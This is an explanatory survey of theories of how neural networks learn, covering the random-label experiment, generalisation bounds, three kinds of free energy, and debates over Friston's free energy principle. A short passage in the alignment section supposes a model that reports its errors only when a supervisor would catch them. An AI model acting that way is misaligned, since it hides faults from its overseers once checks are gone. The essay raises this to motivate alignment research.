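# Judging unifying frameworks for how neural networks learn: free energy, information bottleneck, singular learning theory and others

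## What a unifying framework of learning claims, and what would test it

A unifying framework of learning is a body of theory meant to derive many facts about learning from one principle. Some frameworks cover only artificial neural networks. Others also cover brains, and a few cover every physical system that persists over time. They attract interest because practice is well ahead of explanation. Engineers can train networks that outperform people at many tasks, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge at the start of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an otherwise optimistic paper, that no unified account explains why or how the training succeeds.

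A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. One such function might take in the pixels of a small photograph and put out a label, "frog" or "truck". The loss is a score for how wrong the labels are across a set of examples, so a network that labels every frog a truck has a high loss. Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. At each step the training program works out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce the loss, and shifts them all slightly in that direction:

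$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Generalisation is good performance on data that was not used in training, such as labelling a new photograph of a frog correctly. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, if three training points lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through them, and a learner that always returns the straight line has an inductive bias towards it.

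A Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees it land heads three times, should favour the two-headed hypothesis by 8 to 1. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A playing card's suit and colour have one bit of mutual information.

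### The random-label result

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee good labels on new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how wide the gap between performance on the two can be. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and kept the networks and training settings the same. One frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship", so there was no relationship between images and labels left to learn.

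One of their networks, with about 1.65 million parameters, matched 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on test photographs, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also matched 100% of its training set, and it scored 85.75% on the test photographs. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

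The team also trained networks without regularisers, the usual safeguards against overfitting. The 85.75% figure comes from a run with neither data augmentation (random crops and similar variations on the training images) nor weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Augmentation raised it to about 89%. Regularisers help, but a network can generalise without them, and most of the networks could still memorise random labels when regularisers were used.

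This mattered because the textbook explanation of generalisation relied on a theorem about capacity, which is how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theorem for philosophers. If a class has finite capacity, then with enough data there is a high probability that every function in the class has a training error close to its true error, and this guarantee is stronger when capacity is lower. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can match random labels on average, which is nearly what Zhang and colleagues tested. A class that can match any random labelling scores close to the maximum, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the true error of its functions.

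The theorem is still true, but its conditions don't hold, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. They also argue that no bound of the same type can avoid the following problem. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of labels is irreducible noise. A network that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error, but its true error cannot fall below $q$, so the gap between the two is at least $q$, however much data there is.

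How strange is any of this? Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, conveys the puzzle with a comparison: fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 points and expect nonsense, but train a network with 500,000 parameters on 50,000 handwritten digits and it generalises well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that the contrast lies between networks and polynomials. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It gives sensible curves on structured data and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern. What these learners have in common is a large supply of functions together with a mild preference among them, and Wilson cites a long-standing bound that covers the case:

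$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{true}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,w(h)}}$$

The left side is the true error of a function $h$, and the first term on the right is its training error. $\Delta$ is the range of possible errors, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $w(h)$ is the weight the analyst assigns to each function before seeing the data. The bound does not include the size of the class, so a function that fits the data and had a high weight beforehand gets a good guarantee even if the class also contains functions that fit noise. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation.

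Wilson's examples show that networks are not unique in this respect. But the bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data already had high weight, which depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to all explanations based on networks' preference for "simple" functions. In the classical theory, a theorem tied the simplicity of a class of functions to generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, which also depends on the language used to describe it. These explanations therefore assume, without argument, that simple functions generalise. Why a network's inductive bias should suit photographs and text remains an open question, and it is the main one a unifying framework is meant to answer.

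### Theorem, assumptions, hypothesis, interpretation

A principle here means a general mathematical statement that has no consequences for any particular system until someone adds modelling assumptions. Adding them produces a model, a specific account of one kind of system, which measurements can contradict. Any framework therefore has at least four layers: a theorem, the assumptions that connect the theorem to real networks, an empirical hypothesis about how those networks behave, and an interpretation of what the other three mean. Each layer needs its own kind of support. A proof establishes the theorem, measurements give evidence for or against the assumptions and the hypothesis, and the interpretation is judged mainly by whether it leads anyone to a better hypothesis.

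An invented case shows how the accounts get mixed up. Call it settling theory.

- **Theorem:** a quantity that has a floor and never rises must converge to some value. This is true, and a first-year student can prove it.
- **Assumption:** during training, the loss of a network never rises from one step to the next.
- **Hypothesis:** networks whose loss settles early generalise better than networks whose loss settles late.
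- **Interpretation:** learning is a search for rest.

A laboratory now trains 200 networks, finds that the loss curve flattens in every one, and reports 200 confirmations of settling theory. The flattening is only weak evidence for the assumption, because every other account of training also predicts it. It has no bearing on the hypothesis, because nobody compared networks that settled early with those that settled late on new data. Yet a reader who sees the proof, the 200 curves and the phrase "search for rest" in the same abstract will think that mathematics and experiment together support a view about the nature of learning.

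Critics can make the opposite mistake by declaring settling theory refuted when they plot the loss step by step and see it sometimes jump upwards, as it does in almost any real run. The jumps refute the theorem's assumption, but the theorem remains valid, and the hypothesis might still be true for other reasons. If a later study found that networks that settle early do generalise better, that would be a useful discovery, but it would not depend on the theorem.

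Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint about simplicity describes a real case in which an interpretation ("Occam's razor") makes a theorem about something else seem to support a hypothesis. Skalse makes a similar criticism of singular learning theory, accepting the mathematics but denying that it explains generalisation.

### Three quantities with one name

Much of the appeal of unification comes from the similar equations used in physics, statistical inference and machine learning, which even share the term "free energy". The resemblance is partly a mundane result of taking logarithms. The energies of separate physical systems add, while the probabilities of independent events multiply. Because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, anyone can define the "energy" of a possibility as minus the logarithm of its probability, and so rewrite a table of probabilities as a table of energies.

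Entropy gets in by counting. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, retell an old derivation: drop a large number $N$ of balls into a few buckets at random and ask how many arrangements lead to a given set of proportions $p$. The logarithm of that number, per ball, approaches $H(p) = -\sum p \log p$, the entropy. An even spread has the highest entropy because the most arrangements produce it. Combine the two ingredients and the common form is expected energy minus entropy, with a constant $T$ to convert the units:

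$$F(p) = \langle E \rangle_p - T\,H(p)$$

The angle brackets mean an average under $p$. Minimising the energy term alone would put all the probability on the single lowest state, and maximising the entropy alone would spread it evenly. The minimum of $F$ lies in between, at the Boltzmann distribution $p^*(z) = e^{-E(z)/T}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. A line of algebra then gives

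$$F(p) = -T\log Z + T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So $F$ is never less than $-T\log Z$, and the amount by which it exceeds that value measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. All three free energies have this form.

**Thermodynamic free energy** is the original free energy. $E$ is physical energy, $T$ is temperature, and $F$ is the part of the energy that can do work at constant temperature and volume. If every molecule in a box moves left, their motion can drive a turbine, but if the same energy is in random motion, not all of it can become work.

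**Variational free energy** is used in approximate inference. The "energy" of a hidden cause $z$ is $-\log p(x,z)$, the negative log of its joint probability with the observation $x$, and $T$ is 1. The minimum of $F$ is then $-\log p(x)$, which measures how surprising the observation is under the model. Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, and the grass gets wet with probability 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if not. If the grass is wet, the surprise is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A guess that leaves rain at 50% has a variational free energy of 0.92 nats, and the correct posterior, 80% rain, lowers it to 0.69, equal to the surprise. An algorithm can therefore find or approximate the posterior by lowering $F$ without first computing $-\log p(x)$, which is useful when the sum over hidden causes is too large to carry out.

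**Bayesian free energy** is a score for a whole class of models. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, defines it as minus the logarithm of the probability that the class gives to the data, averaged over its parameters:

$$F_n = -\log \int \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i|\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, the distribution over parameters before any data. Take ten coin tosses with eight heads, in a particular order. The class "fair coin" gives a free energy of 6.93 nats; the class "coin of unknown bias, all biases equally likely" gives 6.20, and so fits the tosses better even after the averaging. In the common form, the energy of a parameter setting is its total log loss on the data, the entropy counts relative to the prior, and $F_n$ is the floor itself. Watanabe also gives the link to generalisation: on average, the rise in free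 energy from one extra observation equals the expected loss in predicting that observation.

| | Thermodynamic | Variational | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over | states of a physical system | hidden causes of an observation | parameters of a model class |
| "Energy" | physical energy | minus log joint probability | total log loss on the data |
| What brings it down | exchange of heat with the surroundings | an inference algorithm | nothing, once class, prior and data are given; analysts compare classes by it |

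The list of correspondences between physics and statistics can be long. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, match sample size with inverse temperature, the prior with the density of physical states, and the averaged probability of the data with the sum $Z$. The analogy is good because many parameter settings stay plausible when there is little data, much as a hot system moves among many states, and the posterior concentrates around the best settings as data accumulates. Vijay Balasubramanian had made the central observation earlier, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*. The correspondence even extends to a physical law. In physics, each degree of freedom has thermal energy equal to half the temperature, when both are in the same units, and a well-behaved statistical model with $N$ observations loses $1/(2N)$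 nats of predictive accuracy for each parameter. But statisticians already had that second result. LaMont and Wiggins also acknowledge at least one rival proposal for what should count as temperature, since theorists have to choose the definition here and can't settle it by measurement, as they could for a gas.

Anything provable from the shared formula alone holds wherever the formula applies, so techniques developed in one field can be used in another. Statisticians, for example, have benefited from physicists' approximations. But sharing a formula doesn't mean that two systems share a mechanism. Gottwald and Braun note that an analyst who starts from any positive weights can always invent an energy and a temperature to match, which doesn't explain why those quantities should exist in the system. They call the free energies of constrained optimisation and of variational inference "inherently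 distinct", although one line of algebra converts each into the other. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, also distinguishes between two free energies. His *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) treats thermodynamic free energy as an attribute of an ensemble of particles and variational free energy as an attribute of a single particle.

Gottwald and Braun also separate two readings of any such model. The "as if" reading is that the mathematics describes what a system does, just as a thrown ball moves as if it were solving an equation. The mechanistic reading is that steps of the calculation correspond to events inside the system, such as signals between neurons. This is a much stronger claim and needs evidence from inside the system. Similar caution applies to neural networks. Gradient descent lowers the loss, but whether a training run also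 lowers some free energy depends on how the noise in the steps behaves, and only measurement can establish that.

### Prediction, retrodiction and redescription

A result can support a framework strongly or not at all, depending on how the framework accounts for it. A novel prediction is a result that someone derived from the framework before it was known, and that rival accounts gave no reason to expect. A retrodiction derives a result that was already known. A redescription only restates a known result in the framework's own vocabulary. Gottwald and Braun give the example of rewriting a probabilistic inference as the minimisation of "surprise", which changes the scale from probabilities to logarithms but adds no new feature.

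The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement over whether a theory must predict a fact before it is known back to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory that predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by chance, while Mill thought such successes were fit to impress "the ignorant vulgar". Timing alone seems to be the wrong criterion. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, but this retrodiction was still powerful because Einstein did not use the drift to build the theory and Newtonian mechanics did not predict it.

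A better test, from John Worrall's account (also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), is what the theorist had to adjust to fit the data. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can work it out from the bright and dark fringes in a two-slit experiment, and the completed theory will then fit those fringes, but that fit is no evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern in a different experiment, that is evidence. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* suggests that building a theory around known data is a fault only when the method has no guard against overfitting. Without one, a theorist with enough free choices can fit the data perfectly, as the network did with the random labels, and the fit carries no information about the next case.

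A framework should be judged by tests it could have failed. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test severe when the hypothesis would probably not have passed if it were false. The flattening loss curves were not a severe test of settling theory. The random-label experiment provides a good test for explanations of generalisation. If a proposed explanation applies equally well to the network that memorised random labels, it does not explain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues used this test to rule out several classical explanations, including uniform stability, which depends on the training algorithm but not on the labels.

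When a model based on a framework fails, the framework's supporters can replace one of the model's assumptions and keep the framework's central principle. Imre Lakatos thought this was respectable only if the revised version led to some new and unexpected fact. He considered a research programme degenerating if its revisions never did. A fair test of a framework therefore needs a model specific enough to fail, a result that would count as failure, and agreement beforehand on whether that result would count against the model's assumptions or the framework's principle.

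### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including in situations that training didn't cover. Training data only partly determine whether a system will do so. Suppose developers train a model to report its own errors, but in every training case a supervisor would have caught the error anyway. The rules "report errors" and "report errors that someone will catch" fit the data equally well. Which rule the network follows once the checks are gone depends on its inductive bias. Skalse therefore thinks that an account of where this bias comes from and how it works would be very useful for alignment. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will identify the variables that matter for oversight and control, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

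The demand goes beyond explaining the puzzle of the random labels. Test photographs in CIFAR-10 come from the same source as the training photographs, and the classical theorem and Wilson's bound both assume that test and training data share a source. A framework might therefore explain the 85.75% completely and still give no guidance about a model in a new kind of situation.

The most prominent unifying claims come from five bodies of work. The free energy principle treats perception, action and learning as ways of reducing variational free energy. The information bottleneck describes learning as discarding information in the input that is irrelevant to the label, as measured by mutual information. Singular learning theory derives the behaviour of the Bayesian free energy from the geometry of the loss near its lowest points. Work on infinite-width limits studies networks as the number of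 neurons per layer grows without bound, and contributes to a wider programme called learning mechanics. Finally, a family of formal mappings applies concepts from physics to deep learning. One such concept is the renormalisation group, a method for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales.

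## The free energy principle: what is proved and what is assumed

Karl Friston first proposed the free energy principle as an account of the sensory cortex, the part of the brain that infers the causes of signals from the eyes and ears. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, describe how he then broadened it. By 2009 the principle covered any biological system "from single-cell organisms to social networks", and in 2013 Friston wrote that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, extend it to any "thing" that settles into a steady state away from thermal equilibrium, and give a mercury thermometer as one example.

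The original argument starts from survival. Colombo and Wright retell a thought experiment by Friston and Stephan in which a snowflake has wings, so it can stay at a cold altitude instead of drifting into warm air and melting. Living things likewise act to keep their temperature and chemistry within narrow limits. Anything that keeps to a narrow range of states has low surprise on average, where surprise means minus the logarithm of a probability. An organism can't calculate its own surprise, because it would have to sum over every possible cause of what it senses, but it can lower its variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise. So an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its average surprise low, and stays intact.

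That argument is that minimising free energy leads to survival. Friston's 2013 sentence is the converse, that creatures that survive minimise free energy. This doesn't follow, since a creature might hold itself together in some other way. Much of the later mathematics is an attempt to close this gap.

### Surprise plus a divergence

Write $x$ for an observation, $z$ for its hidden cause, $p(x,z)$ for the probability a model gives to the two together, and $q(z)$ for a guess about the cause. Variational free energy is

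$$F(q,x)=\sum_z q(z)\,\log\frac{q(z)}{p(x,z)}$$

The joint probability $p(x,z)$ equals $p(z|x)\,p(x)$, and $p(x)$ doesn't depend on $z$, so it comes out of the sum:

$$F(q,x)=\underbrace{-\log p(x)}_{\text{surprise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}_{\text{divergence}}$$

Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Only the divergence depends on the guess, so improving the guess lowers $F$ until the guess matches the exact posterior. After that, changing the guess cannot lower $F$.

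In the earlier wet-grass example, the joint probabilities with wet grass are 0.4 for rain (half of 0.8) and 0.1 for no rain (half of 0.2). They add up to 0.5, so the surprise is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.693 nats. An observer who sees the wet grass and still gives rain a 50% chance has a free energy of

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=0.1116+0.8047=0.916$$

| Guess that it rained | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
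|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 80% (exact posterior) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0.693 | 0.094 | 0.787 |

The last row is there because overconfidence has a cost too. All of this is ordinary statistics, and nobody disputes it.

### Acting, and the dark room

An organism can also change what it observes. Suppose a lizard's model gives probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. If the lizard feels cold, its surprise is 2.30 nats, and revising its beliefs about the cause cannot bring free energy below that. If it walks to a sunny rock and feels warm, its surprise falls to 0.105 nats.

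Active inference is the theory that organisms use both routes, revising beliefs to fit the world and acting on the world to fit the beliefs. Programs built on it compare plans by their expected free energy, which in a common form is

$$G(\text{plan})=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x|\text{plan})\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\text{plan})}\,H[p(x|z)]$$

The first term, risk, is the gap between the observations a plan would probably bring and the preferred observations specified in the model. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, so the agent has a reason to prefer informative places. If the lizard's temperature sense is reliable, ambiguity is zero. Staying in the shade, with a 20% chance of warmth, then scores 1.36 nats. Moving to a rock with a 90% chance of warmth scores zero, so the lizard chooses the rock because its score is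 lower.

In the free energy principle, surprise is relative to a model. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, count a state as surprising when it is uncharacteristic of the kind of thing in question, as being out of water is for a fish. This answers the old objection that a creature that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and never leave, because nothing unexpected would happen there. An animal whose model gives high probability to eating and moving about would soon find the dark room very surprising.

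This answers the objection, but the principle alone no longer determines whether the animal leaves the dark room. If it leaves, a theorist can say that its model treats dark rooms as improbable, and if it stays, that its model treats them as normal. The principle yields a prediction only once other evidence has fixed the model.

### From persisting to inferring

To show that whatever persists also minimises free energy, Friston has to distinguish a thing from its surroundings, and he uses the Markov blanket to do this. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for probabilistic networks. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, leave the rest of the network with no further information about it.

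Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour who hears the alarm may telephone. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge, which is included because it is another possible cause of the alarm. Once those four are known, the neighbour's call adds no information about whether anything moved.

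Friston divides a system's states into internal ones $\mu$, external ones $\eta$ and a blanket $b$ between them. The blanket has sensory states, which internal states don't directly influence, and active states, which external states don't directly influence. The blanket condition is

$$p(\mu,\eta\,|\,b)=p(\mu\,|\,b)\,p(\eta\,|\,b)$$

With that in place, the argument in Friston and colleagues' version goes roughly as follows.

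1. Assume that the system changes through a regular flow plus random noise, and that it has a steady state, meaning a fixed long-run probability $p(x)$ for each configuration $x$ of the whole system. Mathematicians can then write the flow as $f(x)=(Q-\Gamma)\nabla\Im(x)$, where $\Im(x)=-\log p(x)$ is surprise. The $\Gamma$ part runs downhill in surprise and offsets the noise. The $Q$ part, or solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states.
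2. Assume that the blanket condition holds and that certain circulating flows across the blanket are absent. The flow of internal and active states then depends only on the surprise of the internal and blanket states.
3. For each blanket state there is an average internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over external states. Pair the two, and treat the average internal state as encoding a "belief" about what is outside.
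4. Add the divergence between this belief and the true distribution to the surprise, which gives a free energy. If the divergence is the same everywhere, free energy and surprise have the same slopes, and a system that moves down one also moves down the other.

In the thermometer, the room's temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is sensory, the mercury's volume is active and the height of the column is internal. If the bulb's temperature and the mercury's volume are known, the room's temperature adds no information about the height. Each average height corresponds to a range of likely room temperatures, and this range is the height's "belief" about the room.

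Much of this is a change of description. For example, a bead in a randomly shaken bowl of syrup spends most of its time near the bottom, so the bottom is by definition its least surprising position. On average the bead sinks towards less surprise, but gravity and drag already explain that motion. The pairing of inside with outside might add something more interesting, but the critics found problems with it.

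### Objections to the proof

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) go through Friston's 2013 argument step by step. They first attack the assumption that a separation in the dynamics implies a separation in the statistics. Unlike in the alarm network, a body and its surroundings influence each other in loops, so internal and external states can stay correlated even when the blanket states are known. Biehl and colleagues give an example of each kind of separation occurring without the other.

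Biehl and colleagues then grant both kinds of separation and dispute the central lemma, that there is always a belief, encoded by the internal states, whose free energy the flow descends. They construct systems for which no such belief exists, and show that where one does exist, it may be badly wrong. The 2013 proof treats the divergence as zero because its slope is zero, but a function can have zero slope at any value, and they give a system in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large. They note that none of this affects work that assumes an agent that minimises free energy and studies its behaviour.

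Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations are correct but "none confound the FEP". They concede that early versions left out the condition that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others. They also say that the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, so inference appears only on average. The 2013 paper had not specified this. They argue that the size of the divergence doesn't matter, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slopes.

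That last reply is right about the motion, but it does less to justify the word "inference". In the wet-grass example, a guess with a large divergence is a bad guess, and a system whose "beliefs" may be wrong by any fixed amount is inferring only in a very weak sense. Friston and colleagues also say that nothing guarantees a constant divergence, which is why their equation has an approximation sign. The repair also changes which part of the system the belief belongs to. An average internal state that depends only on the blanket state is a fact about the blanket, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that the inside of the system holds the belief.

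Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the remaining assumptions hold. They studied noisy linear systems with weak coupling, which are the simplest that can show the required dynamics and can be solved exactly or as a series. When coupling is so weak that only first-order effects count, a blanket appears automatically. At second order it generally fails, unless the coupling strengths cancel or the wiring has a special form, such as a one-way loop. Removing the solenoidal flows between the blocks of states is harder still, because the blocks must then influence each other symmetrically. Living things don't meet this requirement, since a bacterium affects its pond very differently from how the pond affects the bacterium.

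Aguilera and colleagues also challenge the assumption that the average flow shows how the average state will move. The average flow for a given blanket state pools every occasion on which the system is in that state, whatever its history, but the actual path depends on the history. In their simulations, the most likely external state diverged from the path implied by the free energy gradient, even in a favourable case with the noise cut to a thousandth. To first order, in the systems that do satisfy the condition on solenoidal flows, the gradient implies no movement at all, while the real quantity keeps moving.

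Two replies accept the calculations. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, blame an unfortunate choice of notation in a 2020 paper for the confusion of the two averages, and deny that the principle needs them to be equal. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, explains the negative result by saying that "linear systems are not interesting" because they settle to a fixed point and have nothing to track. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version using the probabilities of whole paths instead of states will recover the principle's explanatory power.

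Both sides agree about the mathematics here but disagree about nonlinear systems. Aguilera and colleagues think that these will generally break the conditions more badly, while Sakthivadivel thinks that the principle will be most informative there. A mercury thermometer is close to a linear system, which counts slightly against the defence.

### Boundaries and maps

Bruineberg and colleagues dispute a different kind of assumption, that a statistical boundary is a physical one. The original tool, which they call a "Pearl blanket", is part of a model, and scientists use it to decide which variables to ignore. Removing the power surge from the alarm network shrinks the blanket around "movement", though nothing in the house has changed. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as the edge of a cell or a mind. Philosophers have used such blankets to argue about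 where minds end. Bruineberg and colleagues think these arguments need extra philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics can't supply.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome the distinction but think it too sharp. Their commentary, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, proposes a continuum between the two readings. This seems to fit scientific practice, where a useful variable often turns out to correspond to something real. But a modeller still has to show where on the continuum a given blanket lies.

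A related charge is that Friston's school confuses the map with the territory by treating inference, a feature of its models, as a feature of the things modelled. Ramstead and colleagues answer that the principle is a map of those parts of the world that themselves act like maps. One part of the scientist's model tracks another, and the scientist describes this tracking as inference. The system need not literally calculate anything, although the paper mentions that stronger versions of the view have defenders. This is the "as if" reading that Gottwald and Braun separated from claims about mechanism. The defence works on that reading, but the principle then can't serve as evidence that neurons compute prediction errors.

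Ramstead and colleagues go further and call a free energy model the optimal model of a system, citing a proof that it is equivalent to the method of maximum entropy, which picks the least committal distribution that fits the known constraints. They acknowledge that the model is optimal only relative to those constraints, so poor constraints produce a poor model. They also say that the chosen model "does most of the heavy lifting" in studying a specific system.

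### Can anything count against it?

Critics complain that the principle is unfalsifiable, and its proponents largely agree. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call it "(almost) tautological". So the real dispute is over what follows. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, gives the clearest case against it. Byrnes, a physicist by background who writes about brains and AI safety, reasons in effect like this:

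1. The principle is a theorem about things that hold themselves together, so no observation can contradict it.
2. Whatever follows from the theorem also follows from the theorem's own premises, without any mention of free energy.
3. A researcher may therefore ignore the theorem unless using it saves work.
4. For understanding how brains work, it saves none.

Ramstead and colleagues accept that no observation can contradict the principle, and compare trying to falsify it to trying to falsify calculus. Only the specific models that people derive with it can fail. However, a supposed theorem can be wrong, as the 2013 lemma was. Whether a brain meets the theorem's conditions is also an empirical question, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues allow that the principle may be falsifiable to that extent. Strictly, no animal has a steady state, because animals age and die, so it matters a great deal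 how well the result holds when its conditions are met only approximately.

The point about derivations is a matter of logic, and Byrnes draws a practical test from it. When someone claims that the principle implies that organisms do some particular thing, one can look for a very simple toy system that keeps itself intact without doing it. One such system is enough to refute the claim.

Byrnes compares two kinds of tautology to judge whether the free energy principle saves work. The first is like Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. A physicist could prove without it that a molecule alone in space keeps its angular momentum, but the direct proof would be no easier than proving the whole theorem and applying it, so avoiding the theorem would be silly. The second kind is mathematical trivia, which is just as true but can be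 ignored without losing anything. Byrnes has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it, and so considers the principle trivia.

Proponents like the Noether comparison too. A footnote in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* credits Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the linear-systems critique, with suggesting that it might be a better analogy than the usual one to Hamilton's principle of least action. Physicists use least action to derive the motion of a ball or a planet. According to the same paper, least action doesn't explain how to throw a ball, but it supplies what is needed to simulate the throw.

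Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, found that other writers call the free energy principle and the principle of least action (Hamilton's principle) similar, analogous or equivalent, or treat one as a version of the other. They deny in their subtitle that the free energy principle is the new Hamilton's principle. Least action organised a mechanics that already predicted the motion of planets and projectiles, whereas the free energy principle arrived without an established mechanics of brains to organise. Applying least action to a thrown ball requires only the formula for kinetic energy minus potential energy, while applying the free energy principle to an animal requires a complete probabilistic model of the animal and its surroundings.

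### Thermostats, lizards and wanting

Byrnes supports the claim about saved work with a quiz. In active inference terms, a thermostat with a heater "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour.

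Anyone who thinks of a thermostat as a feedback controller can answer fairly quickly. The sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. With the AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats call for heat, so the room stays near the lower setting. With the OR gate, it stays near the higher one. The hourly limit lets the room get cold between firings. Byrnes bets that someone who reasoned from the "prediction" would struggle, and that even experts in active inference would quietly switch to feedback control. Byrnes reports no trial of this, but it seems plausible.

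Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, objects that thermostats are the wrong test. Leventov argues that control theory is a very incomplete guide to brains and large neural networks, which are grown or trained rather than designed by engineers as control systems are. A general framework offers a common vocabulary for agents whose design nobody knows in advance. Leventov also points to an experiment, whose design drew on active inference, in which cultured neurons appeared to learn the video game Pong.

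Byrnes would describe the lizard as a reinforcement learner, a system that adjusts its actions to get more reward, with comfortable temperatures as the reward. Leventov replies that this imposes an algorithm on the lizard just as much as active inference does, and that researchers should find out which one predicts its behaviour better. That is surely right, but Leventov then prefers active inference because it is more general and contains a form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case. This is a weaker argument, because a framework whose settings can be adjusted to reproduce its rival's predictions is harder to test.

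Byrnes objects more specifically to lumping perception and action together. When a prediction fails, the senses supply the right answer and the brain can correct its model directly, but when an action fails, nothing reveals which action would have succeeded. Learning to predict and learning to act therefore need at least partly different algorithms, even if one equation covers both. Leventov answers that the two are coupled inside a single animal and that studying the whole is also useful. Both points can be true, but then the single equation gives little guidance about perception and action separately.

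In December 2024 Byrnes also objected that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. A prisoner may want to go home tonight and be certain of staying. In active inference, Leventov explains, "goals are just beliefs about the future". In practice the programs store preferences separately from forecasts, so they can represent the prisoner. But wanting and expecting are still not interchangeable, as the lizard's scores show. A plan that guaranteed warmth would score 0.105 nats, worse than the zero for a plan that leaves the lizard cold one time in ten, because the model assigns warmth a probability of only 0.9. A modeller can fix this by raising 0.9 towards 1, which means treating the number as a strength of desire.

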